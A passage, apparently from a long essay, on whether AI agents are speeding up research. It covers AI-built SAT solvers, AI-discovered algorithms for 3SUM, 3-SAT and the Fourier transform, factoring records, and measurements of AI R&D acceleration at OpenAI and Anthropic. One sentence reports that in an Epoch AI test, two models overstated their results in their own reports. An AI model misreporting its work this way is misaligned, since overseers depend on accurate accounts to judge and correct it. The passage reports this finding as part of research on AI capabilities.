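At the two-year doubling time that Erdil and colleagues assumed for SAT, a fivefold speed-up would take almost five years. At Grace's 5 to 15 percent a year, it would take between 12 and 33 years. Both comparisons favour the specialist solvers, because a general solver has to work on every formula, while a specialist may fail on any formula outside its family. But they also suggest that cheap AI labour could speed up progress in a way that the historical record could not have shown. Human experts could have written a solver for rook problems at any time, but it was rarely worth their while. It often is worthwhile when AI can do it for $37.

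### The 2026 competition

Green and colleagues also combined more than a hundred of their early specialist solvers into a general solver, which they report "won the SAT track" at the 2026 contest. It did not win the main track overall, so the phrase may refer to the ranking on satisfiable formulas or to one of the new categories for AI.

The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* describes separate sub-tracks for solvers that AI generated or tuned. These solvers face the same rules and limits as the others and can win their own awards, but they are not eligible for the regular prizes. A solver partly written by language models had won the main prize a year earlier.

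A combination of Kissat and a tool called Satsuma solved 276 problems and won the regular main-track prize, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a news page from SAtRes, a research group in Karlsruhe. The contest chose a new set of problems, so we can't tell from this number whether solvers have got better or worse since 2025.

Satsuma looks for symmetries. Suppose a company must assign jobs to two identical lorries. Swapping the lorries in any plan gives an equally good plan, so a solver that has ruled out the first need not check the second. Satsuma adds conditions to the formula to exclude such duplicates. Its new version then simplifies the formula, looks for symmetries again and repeats this until it finds no more. An earlier combination of Satsuma and Kissat had entered the 2025 contest but did not reach the top three.

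This appears to have been human research. Satsuma's developers also contributed it to Mallob, which won the 2026 track for solvers that use many processor cores. Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues (2026) state in *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* that their code "has not been AI-tuned" and contains no lines written by AI systems acting on their own. They count Satsuma as part of their own work, although the statement is about the Mallob entry. Mallob solved 300 problems, 18 more than the runner-up, so adding a good human idea again gave a lead comparable to SATLUTION's.

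The rules excluded AI-written solvers from the main track in 2026, so the result doesn't show that human researchers had retaken the lead. It does show that they were still finding substantial improvements. The best comparison would be between the main-track winner's score of 276 and the scores from the AI sub-tracks, since the rules and limits were the same.

### Old ideas and familiar problems

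One reason to doubt that we can learn much about AI research from these results is that the agents may only recombine human ideas. There is good evidence for this. SATLUTION's most useful changes included using bandit methods for more of the solver's decisions, storing conditions more compactly, and using a symmetry-breaking tool that came with one of the five starting solvers. The broad techniques were familiar, and people supplied some of the direction.

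Human contestants recombine ideas too, and their work counts as progress. The objection that agents only recombine ideas therefore matters more for how long a speed-up would last than for whether agents make progress. After thirty years of published techniques, a field has many combinations nobody has tried, and agents can work through them quickly. Once they have used up the good ones, further progress would depend on new ideas. So far, the evidence that agents can produce new ideas in SAT is weaker than the evidence that they can combine old ones.

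The results also depend on the starting point. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, tested four agents on five optimisation problems. The agents generally improved a good human-written program when they could start from one. Starting from nothing, they beat the human programs at factory scheduling but fell far behind them on glass cutting, truck loading and the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

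That may understate what the best agents could do. The agent based on GPT-6 Astra was used only to improve existing programs for two of the problems, so all the failures when starting from scratch came from agents based on the Chinese models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Even some of the improvements look less impressive when compared with changing a single setting. The human-written program for the travelling salesman problem keeps a population of 300 routes and combines parts of them to make better ones. The agents' changes to its code helped, but no more than reducing the population to 100 did. Without a similar comparison for AE and SATLUTION, it is hard to know how much of their gains a human could have achieved by changing a few settings.

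Agents can do well from scratch on a narrower task. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a solver for formulas that contain equations between unknown functions as well as true-or-false variables. It solved 7,468 benchmark problems, compared with 7,500 for z3, a mature solver from Microsoft. But it used CaDiCaL, a human-written solver, for the true-or-false part. After a short hint, the agent found a fast way to handle one notoriously slow family of problems, but it overlooked that anything equals itself until a person noticed the omission.

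A second objection is that language models may have learned from solvers that came later than the ones they compete against. *Autoresearch for SAT Solvers* is a forum thread about an agent that improved a related kind of solver. One commenter there suspected that the agent had picked up techniques from programs outside the contest instead of discovering its own. This is a problem when a new model competes with old winners, as in the work of Green and colleagues. Their agent may have read papers about the families it was working on, and holding back a fifth of the problems does not prevent that.

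The objection is weak for the 2025 results. AE-Kissat-MAB competed against solvers that other teams submitted to the same contest, so there were no later solvers to copy. SATLUTION started from 2024 code, and Yu and colleagues published within weeks of the 2025 results, so a model had hardly any time to learn the new solvers in training.

Fitting the benchmark also explains little of SATLUTION's lead. The agents saw only the 2024 problems, but SATLUTION kept its lead on the 2025 set. Lv and colleagues found that several of their agents' improvements carried over to new problems, including travelling salesman problems with more than twice as many cities. Some fitting is still likely, because problems from one year resemble those from the next.

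The contest's choice of problems somewhat limited how far AE-Kissat-MAB could have been tuned to them in advance. Of the 400 problems in 2025, 184 were new submissions and 116 were older ones that the contest had never used. The other 100 came from an earlier public collection, on which any team could have practised. The SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* requires each main-track team to contribute 20 new problems, and the 2025 contest used at most 20 from any participant. A team could therefore do unusually well on its own problems. Every team had the same opportunity, but a lead of six problems is small enough for this to matter.

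## What happened to algorithm theory and factoring records once AI joined the research?

The SAT contests judge a solver by running it, while algorithm theorists prove how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, on any machine. If a method takes about n² steps for a list of *n* items, doubling the list quadruples the work. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems lowered several growth rates that people had been unable to lower for decades, and AI agents helped break the record for factoring large numbers twice in 16 days. Both fields had a sudden rise in research input, which is mostly missing from the older histories.

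### The pace before 2026

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) is the broadest survey of the pace before AI joined the research. It uses 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves one problem, such as sorting a list. Sherry and Thompson counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the rate at which the worst-case running time grows with the size of the input. The average family gained 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

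Around half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all. Another 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, because a new algorithm replaced exponential growth in running time with much slower growth. For problems with a million items, the median family improved by 15 percent a year, which is within the range for solvers. Algorithms improved in large, infrequent jumps, whereas chips got faster smoothly.

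Progress was also slowing. In the 1970s, theorists improved 34 percent of the known families and discovered 23 new ones, and both rates fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest several possible causes but do not choose between them. Some algorithms may already have been optimal. The easy improvements may have run out, which is the effect β describes in the law of motion. Or researchers may have turned to approximate methods, possibly because progress on exact ones was slow. If most algorithms had already been optimal, extra research would have achieved little, but the results of 2026 rule out that explanation for several of the most famous problems.

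### 3SUM and shortest paths

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do in the list −7, −1, 2, 5, 9. The textbook method sorts the list, then takes each number in turn and looks for two others that bring the total to zero, moving inwards from both ends. For a list of *n* numbers, this takes about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network, such as towns on a road map. The textbook method takes each town in turn and checks whether going through it shortens the route between any other two. With *n* towns, this takes about *n*³ steps.

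Decades of work had sped up both methods only slightly, without lowering either exponent. Theorists came to assume that nobody could lower them, and used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two theorists, reproduces a draft from about two years earlier. Apart from personal opinion, the only reason its author could give for believing the assumption about 3SUM was that many people had tried and failed. As the draft notes, this is not mathematical evidence. Those people were also human researchers, so by the input argument their failures are weak evidence of what other researchers could do.

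In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and the exponent for shortest paths from 3 to 2.9995. Earlier researchers had shown how to translate both problems into multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers, where only some entries of the result matter. Fast multiplication methods split the task into a tree of smaller and smaller multiplications and normally compute every entry. The new algorithm skips each branch that leads only to unwanted entries. This would save little with most methods, but in one that Don Coppersmith built in 1982 on a formula Arnold Schönhage had published a year earlier, the wanted entries share most of their branches, so skipping the rest saves enough to lower the exponent.

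Claude found this algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a fast algorithm for that problem. The session produced 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words) without human input. A person writing 1,000 words an hour would need about five years of full-time work to write as much.

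Alman and Vassilevska Williams then worked out why the algorithm succeeded, simplified and strengthened it, and used it to solve many related problems faster. They replaced one part of the model's argument with translations that people had already published. They had previously tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed. After they finished the paper, Anthropic's model verified its main results in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed within the month.

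### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the version of SAT in which each condition involves three variables. In *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a report for a Chinese science newspaper, 许 (2026) explained that each extra variable doubles the number of combinations. Ten variables have about a thousand combinations, and a few hundred variables have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

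People had found methods that avoid checking every combination, but the work still grew exponentially. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that this exponential growth is unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis is that there is some fixed number *c* above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for *n* variables. If *c* were 0.1, every ten extra variables would double the minimum number of steps.

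OpenAI announced on October 26, 2026 that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the new algorithm's running time as 2^(n·log log n/√(log n)) steps, apart from constants and smaller factors. The number that multiplies *n* in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so no fixed *c* can work, but it shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 for 65,536 variables and falls to a half only at 2^256, or about 10^77, variables.

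Anthropic's model had found its own refutation of the hypothesis ten days earlier. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model produced the core algorithm on October 16 with 14 million tokens and no human input, and researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the effort to understand, check and publish its result. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. By 许's account, Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team wrote a clearer one before publishing. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days.

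Experts had little warning. Earlier that month, Alman and Vassilevska Williams had explained why SAT differed from the problems they had just sped up. Researchers had long known fast algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths in certain more powerful models of computation, but none for SAT. The pair took this as a sign that SAT might need different techniques from their own, which did not appear to work on it. The AI models found such techniques within weeks.

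### The Fourier transform

The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a recorded sound, into the frequencies that make it up. Calculating each frequency separately takes about *n*² steps for *n* samples. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, reuses partial results and takes about *n* log *n* steps. Phones, audio software and MRI scanners rely on it.

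On October 6, OpenAI released AI-generated solutions to 372 open problems, including a way to compute the Fourier transform in slightly fewer steps. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the number of steps as n·(log n)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". If the constant factor were the same as in the standard n·log n method, this would save about three steps in every ten trillion on a signal with a million samples.

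Seven weeks later, OpenAI proved how far the improvement can go. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the minimum is about n·√(log n) steps, apart from arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm. For a million samples, that is about 4.5 times fewer steps than the FFT, ignoring constant factors. The result applies to linear circuits, the standard theoretical model, in which each step multiplies two available numbers by constants and adds the results. OpenAI supplied a Lean proof, which an outside researcher has rebuilt and rechecked.

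Most of the human work on the October release came after it was published. Distinguished mathematicians had advised OpenAI on the release, but Aaronson wrote the next day that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet.

### Proofs and running times

None of these algorithms is known to be faster at any practical size.

| Problem | Steps before | Steps now | At practical sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
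| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 | Constants are enormous |
| All-pairs shortest paths | n³ | n^2.9995 | Constants are enormous |
| 3-SAT | 2^(cn) | 2^(n·log log n/√(log n)) | Same as trying every combination |
| Fourier transform | n log n | n·√(log n) | No known practical use |

If the new 3SUM method had the same constants as the old one, its lower exponent would save about 1 percent of the steps on a list of a million numbers. To halve the work, the list would need about 10^376 numbers. But Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the constants as "enormous" and say the algorithms may be impractical in their current form, though they expect that people can lower the exponents further.

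The 3-SAT result is even further from practical use. Stefan Szeider, one of the researchers who ran old and new SAT solvers on a computer from 1999, analyzed the algorithm in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. He calculated from the settings in OpenAI's paper that its best version simply tries every combination on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. Practical solvers have done much better than such exhaustive search since the 1990s by learning from contradictions. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that a version of the new algorithm "will never beat" that technique in practice.

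Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, wrote that the October method for the Fourier transform beats the old one only "in some VERY theoretical sense". Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications for any of the October results, but he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas would find new uses for them, some practical.

In the past, a better growth rate usually meant a faster program for large problems. When Sherry and Thompson counted the steps of old and new algorithms with constants included, they found nearly the same improvements as from the growth rates alone. The main exception they name is fast matrix multiplication, where they knew of no working implementation of the leading methods because the constants are so large. The new algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths are built from the same kind of mathematics, so their growth rates are a poor guide to how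 fast they would run in practice.

So far, these discoveries have produced no software progress. They are evidence of how fast AI can find and prove new ideas, which is only one step in making better software. The agents that improved SAT solvers had ideas that were much less original, but their programs ran faster.

### Two factoring records in 16 days

Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it, as 3 and 7 give 21. This is very hard for numbers with hundreds of digits, and RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on that difficulty. Researchers measure progress by factoring numbers from a published list of challenges, each the product of two large primes.

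Grace found that the largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year over the two decades before 2013, while computing power increased about ten-thousand-fold. Progress then slowed. The 232-digit record set in December 2009 stood for almost ten years. The record reached 250 digits (829 bits) in early 2020 and stayed there for six and a half years.

The factoring record was broken twice in September 2026. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored a 260-digit (862-bit) number on September 3 with the company's coding agent, Devin. On September 19, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored a 270-digit (896-bit) number with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, and Lu and Weis ran it on otherwise idle machines.

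The 20 extra digits equal 3.6 years of progress at Grace's rate, and exceed the record's gain between 2009 and 2020. But if the record had kept growing by 5.5 digits a year from early 2020, it would have reached about 286 digits by September 2026, 16 more than it had even after the burst. A forecaster who extended the old trend would have been too optimistic, because extending it meant assuming that people would keep trying.

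Digits are a misleading measure of how much the agents achieved, because each one adds to the work. The standard method for numbers of this size, the number field sieve, takes roughly

exp(1.923·(ln N)^(1/3)·(ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps to factor a number *N*. By this formula, each of the two new records required about 2.6 times as much computation as the one before, or nearly seven times as much in total. If computing power for a given budget doubled every two years, it would have grown about ninefold since early 2020. So faster hardware could have accounted for the whole advance, even with no better method, if someone had done the work of using it.

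The 16 days are also only the time between two results. Work on the second may have begun well before the first was finished, so dividing ten digits by 16 days does not give a meaningful rate.

### Was effort the limit?

A burst like this may occur because the field was always short of research effort, so that more effort would have sped up progress at any time. It may also occur because the new researchers are using up a backlog of gains that nobody had got round to pursuing. Both can be true, since gains are most likely to build up where effort is scarce. But if the backlog explains most of the burst, progress should slow again once it is gone.

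In factoring, the stock probably explains most of the progress. The mathematics was old, the software was free and the hardware had been improving for years, but no one had been willing to do all the specialised programming needed for a record. Agents made that programming much less work, which is also why the specialist SAT solvers appeared. Further records will depend more on computing power. By the same formula, a 1,024-bit number would take about 30 times as much computation as the 896-bit one. Weis said that many organisations with data centres full of graphics processors could now break keys of that size, so another jump is possible, largely through more spending on machines.

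In algorithm theory, a shortage of people is a less convincing explanation, because so many had worked on these problems. The 3SUM algorithm does suggest a stock of unused gains, since anyone could have combined its ingredients, which Schönhage and Coppersmith had published more than forty years earlier. But the gain was not easy to find. Two leading experts had tried something close to it and failed, and a few more researchers like them might not have found it either. The models could search for longer without a break and draw on papers from many fields, so they added a different kind of effort as well as more of it.

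Researchers may have missed some of the gains because they thought them impossible. *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026) discusses another result from OpenAI's release, a method for multiplying large numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps. David Harvey, a mathematician at UNSW Sydney, writes that experts widely believed n log n to be the best possible, whereas most of the other surprising results in the release "were at least supposed to be true". Researchers have little reason to spend years looking for an algorithm they believe is impossible, but an AI system that can try many problems, using few resources on each, wastes less if it fails.

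The timing is strong evidence that research input matters. If progress depended only on time, it would be a remarkable coincidence for so many old problems to be solved in the same month, and for two companies' models to refute the same hypothesis independently within days. The results on 3SUM, shortest paths, 3-SAT, the Fourier transform, integer multiplication and matrix multiplication all count as improvements by Sherry and Thompson's definition. At the rate of the 1970s, the best decade they mention, theorists would have improved about four of the 113 families in a year.

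In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow writes that if the proofs hold up, the field made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. This comparison favors AI because it counts only successes. Fortnow adds that the AI solved under 10 percent of the problems it was given, which implies that OpenAI tried more than 3,700. The 24 hours also refer to the release rather than the research, as the manuscripts that Fortnow and Aaronson link to are dated from September 23 to October 5.

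We also cannot estimate λ, the response of progress to research input, from these results. The 14 and 16 million tokens cover only two successful sessions, and the companies have not published how much AI labour went into the failures. Without that total, we cannot tell whether progress responded strongly or weakly to the increase in effort.

For some problems, the possible gains have now run out. The best known exponent for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers fell only from about 2.376 in 1990 to about 2.371 in 2025. OpenAI's October release lowered it to 2.25, a reduction about thirty times as large as that of the previous 35 years. OpenAI then proved on November 24 that 2.25 is the exact answer, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. The exponent therefore cannot be lowered again, though researchers can still reduce the constants and make the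 method practical.

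## Has the training of language models sped up as AI takes on the research?

Forecasters care most about the software that trains AI models, because a speed-up there could lead to further speed-ups. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both recorded faster progress while their researchers handed more of the work to AI agents. Whether the agents caused the speed-up depends largely on whether it began before or after the researchers handed over the work.

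### Sixfold a year

Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability fell about sixfold a year. They combined many benchmarks into one scale to compare models that had no benchmark in common. Epoch AI publishes scores of this kind as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Sixfold a year is a continuous growth rate of 1.8, well above the 1.1 that Ho and Whitfill used when they estimated the returns to research at OpenAI. With the higher figure, their r would rise from just below 1 to about 1.6. Part of the difference is probably because a capability score includes gains from every stage of training, whereas many older estimates covered only how well a model predicts text.

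Some of these gains also depend on the size of the model. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design, in which each input passes through only part of the network, might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested this on the period from 2012 to 2023. An earlier estimate had put the total gain over those years at 22,000-fold, but at small scale they could account for less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, whose advantage grows with computing power.

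Not every improvement helps more at larger scale. Epoch AI found that layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers passing through a network in a steady range, helped small and large models alike. But when the gain does grow with scale, a company can record software progress for years by training larger models with an idea it already had. Research effort then explains less of the trend than it seems to. Hanson similarly suggests that bigger computers make known algorithms worth using. Davidson thinks the distortion is small in the companies' own figures, because they probably compare new methods with old ones every few months, and the scale of training changes little in that time.

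Better data is another large part of the trend. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* had already pointed to data, and Patel and Han (2026) measured its share in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, far below sixfold. However, their training runs used up to 10^19 operations, about a ten-millionth as many as the largest runs, and they tested only methods that companies had made public.

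### The bend in the loss curve

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems and follow instructions. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss measures only the first stage.

To calculate a model's loss on a test text, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their losses are 0.69 and 2.08, and the average is 1.39. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, which here is 4, meaning the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely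 tokens. Loss is therefore also called log-perplexity.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He regards pretraining as building a compressor, since text that a model predicts well takes less space to store. For example, a token that the model gives a probability of 1/8 needs three bits. He thinks progress on compressors is the key to understanding progress in AI as a whole.

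The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They plotted loss against release date and fitted a line with one bend, leaving out a model that OpenAI had not released. On the fitted line, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. It fell by about 0.07 in the three years before the bend and by 0.12 in the nine months after it. Perplexity improved by about 2 percent a year before the bend and about 14 percent a year after it.

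As Cotra, Denain and Cunningham note, standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. These laws describe loss as

L = E + B·C^(−α)

where *C* is effective computation, meaning the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. *E* is the part of the text that no model could predict, and *B* and α are constants. If *C* grows at a rate *g*, loss falls at a rate of α·g·(L − E). The fall gets slower as loss approaches *E*, even when *g* stays the same.

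By the same formula, loss can fall seven times as fast only if *g* rises at least sevenfold. If OpenAI's old slope had reflected only efficiency gains of sixfold a year, the new slope would require gains of 6^7, or about 280,000-fold, a year. That is hard to believe, so the sevenfold figure is very unlikely to measure how much faster research became. Either the old slope was unusually shallow or something other than research made the new one steep.

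### What else could have bent it

There is good evidence that the old slope was unusually shallow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, which did about as well as GPT-5.5, released at least a year later. By early 2025, OpenAI could therefore reach the loss of an early 2026 model by using more computation, but most of the models it released in those years had higher loss.

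gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, gives a fuller account of the delay in *gw's Shortform*. gw writes that it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements its human researchers had accumulated, and then trained a few progressively larger models with computing power it had previously been unable to use. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

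If this is what happened, the bend appears because OpenAI changed when it used its improvements, and the improvements themselves may have arrived at a steady pace. The fitted lines fall by an average of about 0.047 a year over the four years from late 2022. The slope since February is 3.3 times that average, which is still fast but much less surprising than a factor of seven.

Some of the progress before 2026 also came from improvements that loss does not measure. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which works through a problem at length before answering, has about the same pretraining loss as the earlier GPT-4o. Yet *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives GPT-4o a capability score of 127 and o3 a score of 149, and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Capability would therefore rise over those years while loss stayed nearly flat, which may be why capability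 indices show no break in 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. To explain the gap between the two measures, METR hypothesized in a December 5 research note that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

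The choice of test text could also affect the result. OpenAI admits the sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. One possible source of such an artefact is the release of GPT-4o in 2024, when OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress early in the record, but it cannot explain a bend two years later.

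No model was trained on the test files themselves, but one trained on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's, would predict them better without being much better at anything else. Raschka mentions the proportion of code in the training text as the kind of unglamorous choice that may bring some future gains. A second test on novels or news articles would help to distinguish a model that learns better from one that was simply trained on more code.

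The largest gap in the record is data on computing power. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the computation used to train each model, because without that nobody can say how much of the fall in losses is software progress. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that the company trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated, and that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. So larger training runs do not explain most of the progress at Anthropic, but this leaves open whether people or AI found the better algorithms.

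### How much of the research were agents doing?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) is the most detailed published record of AI labour inside a company. According to the report, the median researcher used coding agents only modestly in January 2026. Until June, the research organisation's agents together ran for fewer hours than its staff worked. By mid-August, the agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices.

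OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. By then the median researcher's AI use had reached $2,400 a day. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. But they failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users (also reported in Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

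Research input grew very quickly, but these numbers don't measure by how much. If an agent's day of work counted the same as a person's, the total in August would have been 4.1 times the human amount. Progress would then be 1.7 times as fast with the λ of 0.39 that Erdil and colleagues fitted to Stockfish's tests, and 4.1 times as fast with a λ of 1. But hours are a poor unit, because an agent can spend a night on an approach that a good researcher would have abandoned after ten minutes, and it can also write in an hour what would take a programmer a week.

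Agents mainly wrote code, fixed faults and monitored experiments. One OpenAI team stopped holding office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, after attendance fell. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what agents produced, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. Between February and July, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

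The number of experiments per researcher rose along with the use of agents and reached a record in August. OpenAI cautions that its computing power had also grown considerably since 2025. The same difficulty arises with Fishtest, where the numbers of programmers and donated machines may have increased together.

### A second speed-up, at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen people and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable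 analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up at the time of its visit, but that other causes had probably contributed when progress first accelerated in late 2025. Readers cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

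If the guess is right, the agents must have much more than doubled research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress takes four to nine times as much labour, because software is only one source of progress and labour is only one input to software. She raises the estimate to perhaps ten times because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimated that AI made them about twelve times as productive. Cotra finds the agreement striking, but both numbers are uncertain, and people may misjudge how long their work would have taken without help. Earlier in the year, Todd had concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much.

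The best objection to METR's reading comes from an earlier speed-up at OpenAI, which nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, raised in response to the assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that, because they were not yet good enough. The pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. The writer suspects that both companies sped up by applying reinforcement learning to reasoning on a large scale, with Anthropic about a year behind.

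Epoch AI found support for the first half of this argument. Progress sped up on three of the four measures of capability it examined when reasoning models appeared. It did not speed up on the fourth, which is based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Models get only five attempts at these problems and no outside tools, and developers had not focused on those conditions in training. A new training method would explain why only some skills improved faster.

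nostalgebraist also finds that the scores rose in a roughly straight line after each change. A new method that a company adopts once could produce a single lasting increase in pace, whereas AI labour grew many times over during 2026 and might be expected to make the line steeper and steeper. Cotra's argument about easy improvements provides a possible answer. A company that has used them up needs ever more labour just to hold a faster pace, so a straight line could conceal a rapidly growing contribution from AI. The capability scores alone fit both accounts, because they do not record how much labour each gain required.

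### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

An agent that only writes code faster is little help to a researcher who has run out of good ideas. Two tests published in October 2026 examined the harder parts of research, and their results suggest different conclusions.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and people eight open-ended AI research tasks. Participants designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so programming skill made no difference. The human standard for each task was the best attempt by any of 24 recruited experts, which is demanding because a different expert could set it on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experiment compute as this standard.

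The models' efficiency in this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, Opus 5.5's 2.3-fold lead is less than four months of progress. The models available in February, when OpenAI's loss curve bent, would have been at most about half as efficient as the best human attempts.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested two models on a less common part of a researcher's work, inventing a new training method. Their method had to be as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, and because they already knew of it, their scores are little evidence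 that they could invent such a method.

Both results can be right. TasteVal gives participants a question that somebody else has chosen and scores them higher for answering it with few experiments, while Epoch AI's test requires them to find the promising direction first. The tests also used different models, and a few months make a large difference at the rate Jaffe and Sherburn report. One invented method is also a very small sample. Human researchers given the same brief and a few thousand dollars might have failed too, since the original method was presumably one of a few successes among many attempts.

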